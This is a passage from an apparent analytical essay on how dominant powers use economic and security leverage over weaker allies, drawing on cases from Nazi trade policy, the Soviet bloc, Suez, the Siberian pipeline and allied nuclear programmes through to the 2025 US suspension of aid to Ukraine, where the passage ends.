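He also found that the smaller governments had choices. The central banks of Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary paid exporters at once and waited for Germany to settle, which put money into circulation and helped their economies recover from the Depression. Romania and Yugoslavia were more cautious. In 1935 Yugoslavia let exporters sell their claims on Germany at a discount, which reached 15%, or about 30% including fees and waiting time. By 1936 it had secured a better exchange rate, paying between 12.83 and 14.50 dinars for a mark that had officially cost 17.6. Asenova concludes that the system gave Germany authority over its partners, but they took part willingly and gained from it in the short run.

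Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used Germany's secret foreign-exchange records for 1938–40 to test whether it had exploited its smaller trading partners. He found that trade policy alone had a small effect. South-eastern Europe had come to rely on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and after adjustment the regional pattern looked much as it had in 1913. Exploitation generally began with military occupation and was then massive.

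Germany could use its leverage for more than low prices. At a conference in Norway in August 1939, the economist Jacob Viner heard much the same account from delegates of one small European country after another. According to his report, quoted in Alacevich (2024), *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*, they had been broadly satisfied for the first two or three years. Then Germany began to press for better prices and for a say in national policy, including a shift away from manufacturing and towards the food and raw materials it needed. Trade figures could look fair while this was happening. The pressure fits Hirschman's theory, but his book took Germany as its main example, so the German case is not an independent test.

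Trade dependence on Germany was a poor guide to what governments did in the war. Bulgaria, the most dependent, joined Germany's alliance in March 1941 but never declared war on the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia, which sold half its exports to Germany, joined the same month, but army officers overthrew its government two days later. Greece sold more than two-fifths of its exports to Germany but fought the German invasion. Hungary and Bulgaria also had a reason unrelated to trade to side with Germany, whose diplomacy had helped them recover territory from Romania. The case therefore strongly supports the claim that reliance was unequal, but only partly supports the claim that it led to compliance. The worst losses came from conquest, and Germany also conquered countries that had traded little with it.

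### The Soviet bloc

After 1945 the Soviet Union controlled its clients in Eastern Europe through the army that had occupied them and the communist parties it had put in power. At first it also took wealth out of them. Bunce (1985), in *The empire strikes back*, estimates that in the first years after the war the region transferred about as much capital to the Soviet Union as the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. She also argues that local leaders gained from the system. They depended on Moscow for their positions but had considerable control over their own economies.

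The limits on their freedom became clear in Hungary in 1956. After an uprising in October, the new prime minister, Imre Nagy, brought other parties into government and on 1 November announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died, some 200,000 fled abroad, and the new government executed Nagy in 1958. Czechoslovakia's leader, Alexander Dubček, tried to avoid an invasion in 1968 by promising to stay in the alliance while he relaxed censorship and reformed the economy. Warsaw Pact armies invaded anyway in August, and within a year he lost his post. So the Soviet Union objected to its clients changing how they governed themselves, as well as to their leaving the alliance.

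Meanwhile Soviet trade with these countries had begun to look surprisingly generous. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* (Vanous and Marrese, 1982), a newspaper article, set out an estimate that started a long dispute. The Soviet Union mainly sold its clients fuel and raw materials and bought their manufactured goods. From 1975 the bloc's prices followed a five-year average of past world prices, so when oil prices rose, the clients paid less than the current world price. In 1980 Poland paid 52% less for Soviet crude oil than for Western supplies, and it sold the Soviet Union fishing trawlers at 149% more than Western buyers paid.

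Vanous and Marrese added up such differences and estimated that the Soviet Union gave up an average of $5.8 billion a year in 1974–78, $10.4 billion in 1979 and $21.7 billion in 1980. They saw the money as payment for allegiance. In return the Soviet Union got bases, a buffer several hundred miles deep, votes in international bodies and loyal parties that reduced its need to keep order by force.

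Other economists accepted that the clients got favourable prices but doubted the size of the subsidy and the motive for it. Crane (1988), in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe*, a RAND study, treats the figures as a firm upper bound. Much of the total depends on what Eastern European machinery would have sold for in the West, which nobody knew because the West bought little of it. Crane also describes a less strategic reason for the high prices the Soviet Union paid for this machinery. Eastern European negotiators reportedly took wine, clothes and appliances to Moscow, and the Soviet officials who accepted these gifts didn't work for the factories that would have to use the machines.

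The economist Josef Brada offered another explanation for the Soviet subsidies in *Interpreting the Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe* (1988), arguing that such subsidies arise in any group of countries that trade mainly with each other. Inside the Soviet bloc, energy was plentiful and good machinery was scarce, so machinery was expensive relative to oil, and the countries that sold it benefited. He compares this with the European Community, whose farm policy gave Denmark a hidden subsidy of $249 per person even though no dominant state was buying its loyalty.

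Yearly changes in the subsidy also count against the idea that it was payment for allegiance. If Moscow had been buying loyalty, it should have spent more on Poland in 1980, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule there. Vanous and Marrese's estimate for Poland doubled that year, from $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion, but their estimates for Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which were quiet, also doubled. A price formula that lagged behind the oil market would produce that pattern without any political decision. Crane favors the explanation that Soviet leaders kept the formula because they feared unrest if energy prices rose too fast.

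Some of the favours were clearly political. Romania, which had refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia, had to pay world prices in hard currency for Soviet oil. Bulgaria, the most loyal client, paid in roubles and resold some of the oil to the West for dollars. But the Soviet Union seems to have made little use of the leverage its subsidies gave it. In *Satellites and Commissars*, Stone (1995) tries to explain why Soviet officials failed to tie the subsidies to important political demands or to check whether clients kept their agreements.

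The bloc's history therefore supports the dependency argument about force but contradicts a simple version of the argument about money. Even with the subsidies, Vanous and Marrese thought that the clients were probably no better off overall, because an independent Eastern Europe would have chosen a more productive economic system. The safe Soviet market also did harm. Brada quotes a Hungarian economist's account of a factory that kept making old-fashioned telephone exchanges for Soviet farms for decades, although it could already build electronic ones. When the bloc switched to world prices and hard currency in 1991, many such products lost their buyers at once, and output fell steeply across the region. Poland's income per head has since more than doubled. That fits Vanous and Marrese's guess, though by then Poland also had access to Western European markets and later to European Union money.

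### Suez, 1956

While Soviet tanks were entering Budapest, British and French ships were on their way to Egypt. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Under a secret agreement with Britain and France, Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October so that British and French troops could enter on the pretext of separating the two sides. The American president, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted a ceasefire and then a complete withdrawal.

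He could put strong pressure on Britain, which had promised to exchange pounds at a fixed rate of $2.80 and needed dollars to keep the promise. Many countries held their savings in sterling and had good reason to sell before the rate fell if they expected it to. Britain's reserves of gold and dollars fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. That left $1,965 million, just under the $2 billion that officials regarded as the safe minimum. Britain could normally have borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the United States was the fund's largest shareholder and would not support a loan while British troops stayed in Egypt. According to Clayton and colleagues, fear of a currency crisis led the British government to comply.

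Egypt had blocked the Suez Canal with sunken ships, and Syrian army engineers had blown up the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. Western Europe needed American oil to replace the lost supplies, and Eisenhower added to the pressure by holding back the emergency plan to provide it.

Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, the day after its paratroopers landed. On 3 December it announced that it would withdraw its troops. One week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion for Britain, the most its rules then allowed. Britain drew $561 million at once and kept the rest in reserve. The US government's Export-Import Bank lent another $500 million, and the run on the pound stopped.

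Money was one of several reasons for the Suez ceasefire. The United Nations General Assembly had voted against the invasion by 64 votes to 5, the Soviet Union had threatened rocket attacks, and the British cabinet was split. The chancellor of the exchequer, Harold Macmillan, is said to have told colleagues on 6 November that Britain had lost £100 million in a week, when the true figure was around £30 million. If he did, ministers were reacting partly to a mistake or an exaggeration. Financial pressure better explains the withdrawal than the ceasefire. By December the fighting was over and the Soviet threat had faded, but the reserves were still falling and the loans still depended on American consent.

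France and Israel faced the same demand but were less exposed to American pressure. France had arranged an IMF credit of $262.5 million in October, before the invasion, and its ministers wanted to fight on. They stopped because the operation was under British command and they could not continue it alone. Israel had left most of the Sinai by late January 1957 but held the Gaza Strip and the area around Sharm el-Sheikh until March. It gave these up after Eisenhower threatened to support sanctions, and only once it had American assurances about the passage of its ships. Britain, which had the weakest currency of the three, gave way most quickly.

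Of the five cases, Suez most clearly supports the first four steps of the dependency argument. Britain had its own atomic bomb, a worldwide navy and the world's second most important currency, yet it could not hold out for six weeks. Suez seems to fit the last step less well, because although Britain lost its freedom to fight this war, holding part of Egypt by force might have done it much more harm. American pressure on three of its own friends also rescued Egypt, a weaker country that was not an American client. Defenders of hegemony have this sort of restraint in mind when they call it a service to small states.

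Britain and France drew opposite lessons from the Suez crisis. Macmillan, who became prime minister in January 1957, rebuilt close relations with Washington and avoided another open break. French leaders put more effort into forces they could use without American consent, including nuclear weapons.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s several Western European countries agreed to finance and equip a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to bring them gas from the Urengoy field in Siberia. European companies were to build the turbines that would keep the gas moving, but the rotors, the spinning parts at the core of each turbine, followed a design by the American company General Electric.

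After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American companies from supplying equipment for the Siberian pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence, even for contracts they had already signed. Reagan was trying to control what a French or Scottish factory sold to the Soviet Union. His officials also argued that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on its gas.

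European governments told the companies to disobey the American rules. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four firms to comply. On 23 August France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan engineering company, to deliver its compressors. Italy and West Germany also backed their manufacturers. In September a Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of another American company to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union, ruling that the United States had no jurisdiction over the contract.

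Washington banned several of the European companies from receiving American oil and gas technology. The companies shipped their equipment anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November. He presented the decision as part of an agreement with the allies on a tougher trade policy. The French government said the same day that it was not party to any such agreement. Gas from the pipeline began to reach Western Europe in 1984.

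The allies had defied the same country that had forced Britain out of Egypt, and several differences help to explain why they succeeded:

- **What the United States could still withhold.** General Electric had delivered some rotors before the ban, and a French company had a licence to make more. The American government could stop new shipments, but it could not take back designs that European engineers already had.
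- **Who had to decide.** A company on its own would probably have obeyed Washington to keep its access to American technology. Orders from its own government made obedience illegal as well as costly.
- **How far the allies agreed.** In 1956 Britain and France had few supporters. In 1982 even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, publicly opposed the ban.
- **What the United States needed from them.** Reagan wanted Western Europe to accept new American nuclear missiles in 1983, and a long quarrel could have put that at risk.

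The policy was also hard to defend. Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were selling to the Soviets while European engineers were expected to boycott them. The policy hurt American companies too. Caterpillar lost an order for pipe-laying tractors to Komatsu of Japan.

The United States did get Western governments to raise the minimum interest rate on export credits to the Soviet Union, as it had long demanded. The Heritage Foundation's *A New Strategy for East-West Trade* criticises France and other governments for lending money for the pipeline at 7.8% when market rates were 16%, and cites estimates that this halved the pipeline's cost. The foundation, a conservative think tank, was campaigning for tighter controls, so its figures probably lean towards the high end, but it had a point that Western governments were helping to pay for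 the pipeline.

The pipeline dispute supports the claims that a dominant power can have a chokepoint and be willing to use it, but it contradicts the claim that clients will comply. The European clients won the dispute, but this exposed them to a different supplier, a danger the United States had warned about in 1982. Forty years later, Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union, and governments there had to find replacements at very high prices.

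### Why quiet clients are missing

All five cases are well known because something went wrong. Thucydides wrote at length about Naxos and Thasos, but the league had well over a hundred cities, and he mentions most of them only in passing, if at all. We cannot tell from lists of payments which of these cities may have been content and which may have seen what happened to Thasos and decided not to revolt.

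Bulgaria in the Soviet bloc illustrates the problem. It never had an uprising like Hungary's, the Soviet Union never invaded it after 1945, and most histories of the Cold War give it little attention. Its calm has at least three possible explanations. Its people and leaders may have felt close to Russia, which had helped free the country from Ottoman rule in the 1870s. They may have valued the cheap oil and the safe market. Or its leaders may have known that Moscow could remove them. Without records from inside the government, nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

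Famous crises are also a biased sample of disputes, because a confrontation usually happens when at least one government misjudges the other. In 1956 Britain expected Eisenhower to stay neutral, and in 1982 Reagan expected the Europeans to give in. The clients' clear defeat in the first case and victory in the second therefore can't be used to estimate the odds in the next dispute.

Cases are more useful for ruling out general claims and for comparing countries that faced the same demand. Britain's retreat shows that a large, rich state can be vulnerable, and the pipeline shows that controlling a technology does not guarantee obedience. Britain, France and Israel faced much the same demand in 1956, and the differences in how long they resisted match the differences in their exposure. But such comparisons are rare, and this one covers only three countries. To learn what happens in ordinary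 years, researchers have to follow whole groups of allies over decades, including those that never quarrelled with their protector.

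## What allies gain and give up

For decades, political scientists have used data on treaties, troops and defence budgets to study what allies gain and give up. Much of their work tests the idea that a weak state gets protection by giving up some of its freedom to act.

### A trade of autonomy for security

James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) gives the standard account of what allies gain and give up. It defines a state's security as its ability to keep the things it values as they are, and its autonomy as its freedom to pursue the changes it wants. When two equals ally, both gain security by combining their armies. In an asymmetric alliance, the weaker state gains security and the stronger state gains autonomy. The weaker state may provide military bases, or let its protector influence its foreign policy and even its domestic policy.

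The 1960 treaty between Japan and the United States comes close to this pattern. One article commits both countries to act if anyone attacks territory under Japanese administration, and the next gives American forces the use of bases in Japan. Japan took on no duty to defend the United States itself.

Morrow expected unequal (asymmetric) alliances to outlast equal (symmetric) ones. When one of two equals grows stronger, they have to renegotiate who gets what. A client mainly contributes assets such as ports and airfields, which are worth as much to the protector whether the client's army grows or shrinks. He tested this on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. Monotonous Menagerie's *Literature Review* (2011), a set of reading notes on a blog, gives his counts as 16 asymmetric and 26 symmetric alliances in the nineteenth century, and 60 and 62 in the twentieth. In both centuries the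 asymmetric ones lasted longer on average. The result does not show whether those clients were satisfied or had nowhere else to go.

Japan's later history fits the model poorly. Miyaoka notes in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that Japan took on more and more of the joint defence work. Guidelines agreed with Washington in 1978 covered attacks on Japan, those of 1997 added crises nearby, and those of 2015 added attacks on other countries. A client that contributes more might expect to regain some autonomy. Yet the area occupied by American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and in 1978 Japan began paying towards the cost of keeping the troops there. Miyaoka also cites Japan's rising defence budget, but this is weaker evidence because he measures it in yen, and for most of the period the budget stayed near 1% of a growing national income.

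One explanation for why Japan hosts American troops is that its government regards them as a tripwire that would automatically draw the United States into a war. The bases are therefore part of the protection Japan receives as well as part of the concession it makes for it, which makes it harder to measure what allies give up. A researcher who counts the bases only as a concession will overstate what Japan has lost.

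The bargain leaves both sides anxious. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes a choice that each ally keeps facing. Firm support reduces a partner's fear of abandonment, but it may encourage the partner to take risks, which raises the supporter's own danger of entrapment. Holding back has the opposite effects. The paper also argues that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one does more to deter the enemy. So a protector that wants leverage has a reason to keep its promise vague, and the client bears much of the danger from weaker deterrence.

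Snyder thought the problem was mild in the NATO of his day. The Western Europeans depended heavily on American protection, but the United States could not let the Soviet Union have Western Europe, however badly the allies quarrelled. The rivalry between the superpowers thus protected them from abandonment as much as the treaty did.

### Counting hierarchy

Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, measured this exchange with two indices. The index of security hierarchy combines the number of American troops in a country per head of its population with a measure of its alliances with states outside the American network. A country with fewer of these alliances scores higher, because a country with other protectors can more easily refuse Washington. Lake scales each part against its highest value in 1995 and averages the two, so no country could score above 1 in that year, though some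 did earlier. The index of economic hierarchy combines trade dependence on the United States with how closely a country's monetary policy follows the American one.

Lake's finding that subordinate states spend less on defence came from the security index. The political scientist Miles Williams re-ran the test on Lake's data for 1950–2000 in *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes. He used a statistical model better suited to defence budgets, a few of which are huge and some zero. His estimate implies that a country scoring 0.1 higher on that index spent about 14% less of its income on defence (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 22%), so a country that would otherwise have spent 4% would have spent about 3.5%. Economic hierarchy had no clear effect. Lake suggested that he may have measured it badly, or that economic ties to the United States may not bring any promise of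 protection.

Williams also found that countries with more security hierarchy started fewer military disputes. In his model, the yearly chance of starting one is up to 8% for countries with the lowest scores and less than 1% for those scoring between 2 and 3, though very few countries ever scored that high.

These estimates compare different countries, after allowing for wealth, democracy, military capability, other alliances and ongoing disputes. They do not show what one country did when its protection changed, so they can mislead. Iceland, for example, would score very high on protection because it hosted several thousand American troops among a few hundred thousand people. It had no army, but it had none before the Americans arrived either. Much of Latin America is also under American protection and has had few wars between neighbours, which would hold down its military budgets with or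 without a protector.

Later work found that the pattern does not hold everywhere. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen had found that most states spend less on defence when they host more American troops, but that NATO members spend more. In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security* (2017), they used data on American deployments from 1950 to 2005 and found, contrary to their expectations, that states spend more when the United States has more troops in the countries around them.

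The 2015 draft of *Regions of Hierarchy and Security* finds that countries hosting American troops tend to spend less on defence only if their neighbours also host them. A state with few or no American troops spends more as the number nearby rises. The draft suggests that troops in one country may worry a neighbour that the United States does not restrain, while countries in a region full of American troops have less to fear from one another. If so, protecting one country can raise defence costs for another that never agreed to the arrangement.

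The NATO result has two plausible explanations. Allen and colleagues argue that NATO members are strong enough to produce security of similar quality to America's, so American troops add to their efforts rather than replace them. West Germany hosted more than 200,000 American troops for most of the Cold War and still built armed forces of nearly half a million. But the United States also sent the most troops to the places it considered most dangerous, where governments had their own reasons to arm. The result also holds in post-Cold War data, which weakens the second explanation but does not rule it out.

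### Three readings of a small defence budget

Even where Lake's result holds, a client's defence budget may be low for different reasons. The client may have given up something of value in return for protection, as in Lake's bargain. It may be free-riding, giving up little for protection that its protector would supply anyway. Or the low budget may be a sign of growing dependence, as a critic of Lake's bargain would say.

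Lake's index records troops and treaties, not what the client conceded, so it can't show whether a client's low military budget reflects lost autonomy or a welcome saving. Allen and colleagues treat the low budget itself as a measure of how much autonomy a state has ceded. That makes sense if the state gave up forces it wanted to keep, but if it was glad to spend the money on pensions instead, the low budget reflects a gain.

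The three readings predict different responses when protection shrinks. A free-rider will start paying for its own defense. A dependent client will be unable to do so, or its protector will object. Christopher Layne, quoted in *Stuck Onshore* (2024), expects allies like Germany and Japan to "step up to the plate" if American guarantees end, since they are rich and technologically advanced.

South Korea is a partial test of whether allies under American protection lose the ability to provide for their own defence. In 1971 President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the American troops there, roughly a third, although South Korea had sent large forces to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, introduced a defence tax in 1975, and defence spending rose from roughly 4% of national income in the early 1970s to about 6% by 1980. South Korea could therefore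 still build up its conventional forces, though its fast-growing economy and obvious enemy made it a favourable case. The United States did object to the secret programme Park began to build nuclear weapons.

### What protection buys

The main benefit of an alliance should be fewer attacks on its members. Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds tested this using defence pacts from around the world between 1816 and 2001. They found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to the university release *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The second result counts against the idea that protection generally makes client states reckless.

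Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports a later study by Leeds, Johnson and a co-author, covering 1816 to 2000, which found that disputes were 25% less likely against states with strong allies than against states with average ones. Such disputes are rare, so the absolute effect can be small. If a rival would otherwise start a dispute once every twenty years, for example, a 25% reduction makes it about once every twenty-seven. The study compares states with stronger and weaker allies, so it does not show how a state would have done with no ally.

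Other scholars doubt that pacts deter. Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers argued that forming an alliance can provoke rivals, as the alliances before 1914 may have done. Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result survived most of the changes their critics made, and that the one change that mattered did not suit a test of deterrence. Morrow then re-analysed the data from both camps in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017). He found suggestive evidence that pacts deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances and provoke when they don't. If so, a pact deters attacks on a client that already faces a known enemy, but may provoke a rival when a client signs it as a precaution.

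The answer also depends on which pacts count. In *Alliances and War*, Williams used data for 1816–2014, recorded only whether each country had any defence pact, and found no significant effect in either direction. Johnson and Leeds had left out secret pacts, which cannot deter anyone, and pacts whose terms did not cover the particular attacker. Those exclusions are reasonable, but a result that depends on them is less secure than one that appears in the raw data.

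Selection effects probably distort all of these estimates in both directions. Endangered countries tend to seek protectors, which makes alliances look less effective than they are, but alliances also look more effective than they are because protectors prefer clients they don't expect to have to rescue.

An unreliable protector may also harm its allies in ways that don't show up in dispute figures. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, show with a formal model that factors that make an alliance look unreliable invite challenges, but also lead its members to make concessions and avoid war. They then tested the idea on disputes started against alliance members. A client that doubts its protector may get through a crisis without fighting by giving the challenger something it wanted.

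A state could instead arm itself rather than rely on an ally. Using 75 years of data on defence budgets and armed conflicts across countries, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) found in *Military Spending and War* that higher spending did not change the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly but lastingly in the long run. They measure conflict differently from Leeds and Johnson, so the two effects can't be compared directly, but neither study suggests that a client could quickly buy a good substitute for a strong ally.

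A second possible benefit is prosperity. Garett Jones and Tim Kane found in *U.S. Troops and Foreign Economic Growth* (2012) that countries hosting more American troops between 1950 and 2000 grew faster. The correlation is hard to interpret because West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all hosted large deployments after wars that had left them poor, and poor countries with educated workers can grow quickly by catching up. The United States also gave them aid and opened its market to their exports. Troops may have encouraged investors by making invasion less likely, but a study of this kind cannot separate that effect from those of aid, trade and catch-up growth.

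### Allies that wanted the bomb

According to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. These weapons would have given them their own substitute for American protection, the most important thing the United States supplied, so their interest suggests that this protection did not fully satisfy them. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds that five of the fourteen NATO members besides the United States had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only one of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, Romania, had done so. The difference probably reflects Moscow's tighter control over its allies rather than greater trust in Moscow among Eastern Europeans.

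Most of the American clients that sought nuclear weapons gave up the attempt, and scholars disagree about what stopped them. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that guarantees are not enough, because a client in a dangerous place cannot be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years. In his account, the protector has to threaten to abandon the client unless it stops and promise to stay if it does, and the threat works when the client depends heavily on the protector's forces.

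Lanoszka sees a contradiction in threatening to abandon clients that seek the bomb, since they seek it because they fear abandonment and the threat should make them want it more. He thinks clients judge a guarantee mainly by the number of conventional troops on their soil, and that large, sudden withdrawals set off nuclear programmes. Once a programme exists, the protector's best means of stopping it is economic and technological pressure, provided that the client relies on it for such things as loans and reactor fuel. If the client doesn't, it may give up its programme for reasons of its own.

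#### West Germany

Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany from 1954 to 1969. Its first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. In July 1956 American newspapers reported a plan to cut American forces by 800,000 men, and Adenauer's government began looking for other ways to get the bomb. It negotiated with France and Italy over joint weapons research. According to a document published by the Wilson Center (1957), diplomats in London and Washington were uneasy about the talks by August 1957. This first attempt fits Lanoszka's account of how nuclear programmes start. It ended because Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France in 1958 and cancelled the nuclear part of the cooperation, not because of American pressure.

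The events of 1963 fit Gerzhoy's argument better. In January, Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with France. The Kennedy administration made clear that American troops might leave if West Germany chose a separate path with de Gaulle. The West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty affirming its commitment to NATO, and in August the government joined the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The United States also offered an inducement, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Miller notes that West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Lyndon Johnson gave up on this plan.

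The last step is the hardest to attribute to coercion. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in November 1969. Nixon had told his officials in February not to press it to join. The government in Bonn had changed since then. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, had become chancellor the month before the signing. Jonas Schneider challenged Gerzhoy's reading in an exchange of letters, *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Schneider and Gerzhoy, 2016), and scholars still debate the case. The evidence suggests that American threats kept West Germany from pursuing nuclear weapons in 1963, and that a German election did much to rule them out in 1969.

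#### South Korea

Park's nuclear programme followed the withdrawal of 1971, as Lanoszka's account predicts. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, American officials began to scrutinize similar purchases elsewhere.

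The United States put both economic and security pressure on Seoul. South Korea needed American loans to build a nuclear power station, and Congress could delay them. In December 1975 the American ambassador also warned that the whole partnership, including security, was at risk. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that April, and it cancelled the French contract early in 1976. This outcome fits both Gerzhoy's and Lanoszka's accounts, and because the two threats came together, nobody can say which Park feared more.

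Later events support Lanoszka's view. Jimmy Carter campaigned for president on a promise to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and in 1977, after he took office, Washington again worried about a South Korean bomb. A South Korean scientist proposed that the United States extend its nuclear protection to the country as it had to Japan. The ambassador was astonished, since South Korea already had that protection, along with American nuclear weapons on its soil. Violations of the rules on nuclear materials continued into the early 1980s. The threat that worked in 1976 had not settled the matter, and the ground troops seem to have reassured South Koreans in a way that the weapons did not.

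#### Taiwan

Taiwan is a cleaner comparison because the United States ended its defence treaty with the island. Taiwan had stepped up its nuclear research after China's first test in 1964 and bought a research reactor from Canada. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, it promised not to reprocess fuel and closed some of its facilities. After the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and the treaty lapsed a year later, Taiwan resumed nuclear work that had military uses.

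In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a Central Intelligence Agency informant, left for the United States. The Reagan administration demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and dismantle its reprocessing equipment, and Taiwan complied within months. The United States no longer had an alliance with Taiwan that it could threaten to end, but it could still refuse to sell Taiwan arms, so some military reliance remained. Taiwan also sold more than two-fifths of its exports to the United States and got around half of its electricity from nuclear power stations that used American-supplied fuel. Of all the episodes, this one best supports the view that economic and technological reliance can stop a client when a defence guarantee cannot.

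Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* (2019) compares Taiwan and South Korea with Israel and Pakistan, and asks why Washington pressed some clients much harder than others. He attributes the difference mostly to what Washington feared from its rivals at the time. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan to supply the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and presidents certified to Congress every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The certifications stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and most American aid stopped with them. Pakistan was far poorer than Taiwan, but that mattered little while Washington needed its help.

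What the allies gave up also varied with their exposure. West Germany, which had a strong economy and helped pay for American troops there by buying American arms, kept the right to enrich uranium and later did so with Britain and the Netherlands. Japan kept both enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. When Lanoszka wrote in 2018, an agreement with the United States still barred South Korea from reprocessing.

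Miller asks why, if American threats were so effective, clients in these cases started programmes that they would have to abandon. He argues that the United States had no reputation for punishing its friends over nuclear weapons until it did so in the 1970s, and that later clients could see what would happen and never began. This selection effect would hide successful threats from anyone who studied only the programmes that were started. Lanoszka replies that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other countries may not have learned much from it. Korda (2018) reviewed the history of threats and guarantees and concluded that using either alone tends to leave a client keeping its nuclear options open.

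It is harder to say whether the clients were worse off without their own nuclear weapons. A South Korean bomb might have deterred the North, or it might have prompted an attack, a Japanese nuclear programme or an American withdrawal. But the clients certainly lost an alternative to American protection. The United States acted partly to prevent nuclear war, but the effect resembled the earlier banking example, in which the hegemon's leverage depends on keeping the home-grown substitute small.

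### How small allies push back

In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Robert Keohane argued that small allies could get a great deal out of the United States by bargaining directly, by building ties with the parts of its government that wanted something from them, such as the armed services that used their bases, and by appealing to Congress and the public. A small ally could also care intensely about one issue while Washington had dozens of others to think about.

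Iceland, which has no army, used the American base on its soil as leverage against Britain. In 1975 it claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 200 nautical miles, and Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers there. Iceland broke off diplomatic relations and threatened to close the base, from which the Americans tracked Soviet submarines. NATO governments pressed Britain to settle, and in June 1976 Britain accepted a limit of 24 trawlers in the zone.

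Weakness can also give a client leverage if its collapse would hurt its protector. In June 1953 the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice that the United States was about to sign with North Korea and China, and he nearly wrecked the talks by having some 27,000 North Korean prisoners released. In return for his promise not to obstruct the armistice, Washington offered a mutual defence treaty, which it had been reluctant to give, as well as economic aid and help in expanding his army. Rhee did not get the war he wanted to reunify Korea, and an American general kept command of South Korea's forces. Seoul regained peacetime control of them only in 1994.

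Carter's plan to withdraw the troops met resistance through the channels Keohane had described. American commanders in Korea opposed it, and Carter removed one of them from his post after he criticized it publicly in May 1977. Members of Congress objected, even though a scandal over South Korean payments to some of their colleagues had made South Korea unpopular there. Army intelligence then raised its estimate of North Korea's strength, and in July 1979 Carter suspended the withdrawal after only about 3,000 troops had left.

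## Security guarantees used as bargaining leverage

Historians learned what Washington had told Bonn in 1963 and Seoul in 1975 only after archives opened. Since 2025 the United States has pressed its partners largely in public, so observers could follow the demands and responses as they happened. Three disputes, over Ukraine, transatlantic trade and Greenland, involved countries that relied on American military support.

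Dependence, a shared interest or ordinary bargaining could explain each outcome. If the cause was dependence, the weaker side gave up something it wanted to keep because losing American support would have hurt more, and it should resist more once it finds substitutes for that support. If the two sides had a shared interest, the weaker side would have taken the same step without a threat. If the outcome was ordinary bargaining, countries that do not need American protection should have received similar terms in similar talks.

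### Ukraine, March 2025

On 28 February 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled with Trump and Vice President JD Vance on camera at the White House. Zelensky would not accept a ceasefire without security guarantees, because Russia had broken earlier truces. On 3 March the United States stopped sending arms, including shipments already on their way. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the halt in intelligence sharing to the same day and describes it as an apparent effort to make Zelensky agree to a 30-day ceasefire.

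The loss of intelligence mattered sooner than the loss of arms. An army can fire stockpiled shells for weeks, but information about where a Russian command post is may be out of date within hours. Ukrainian officers told reporters that they lost data for aiming long-range rockets and had less warning of missile launches. Washington also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that supplied commercial satellite pictures. France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, but it had far fewer satellites than the United States.

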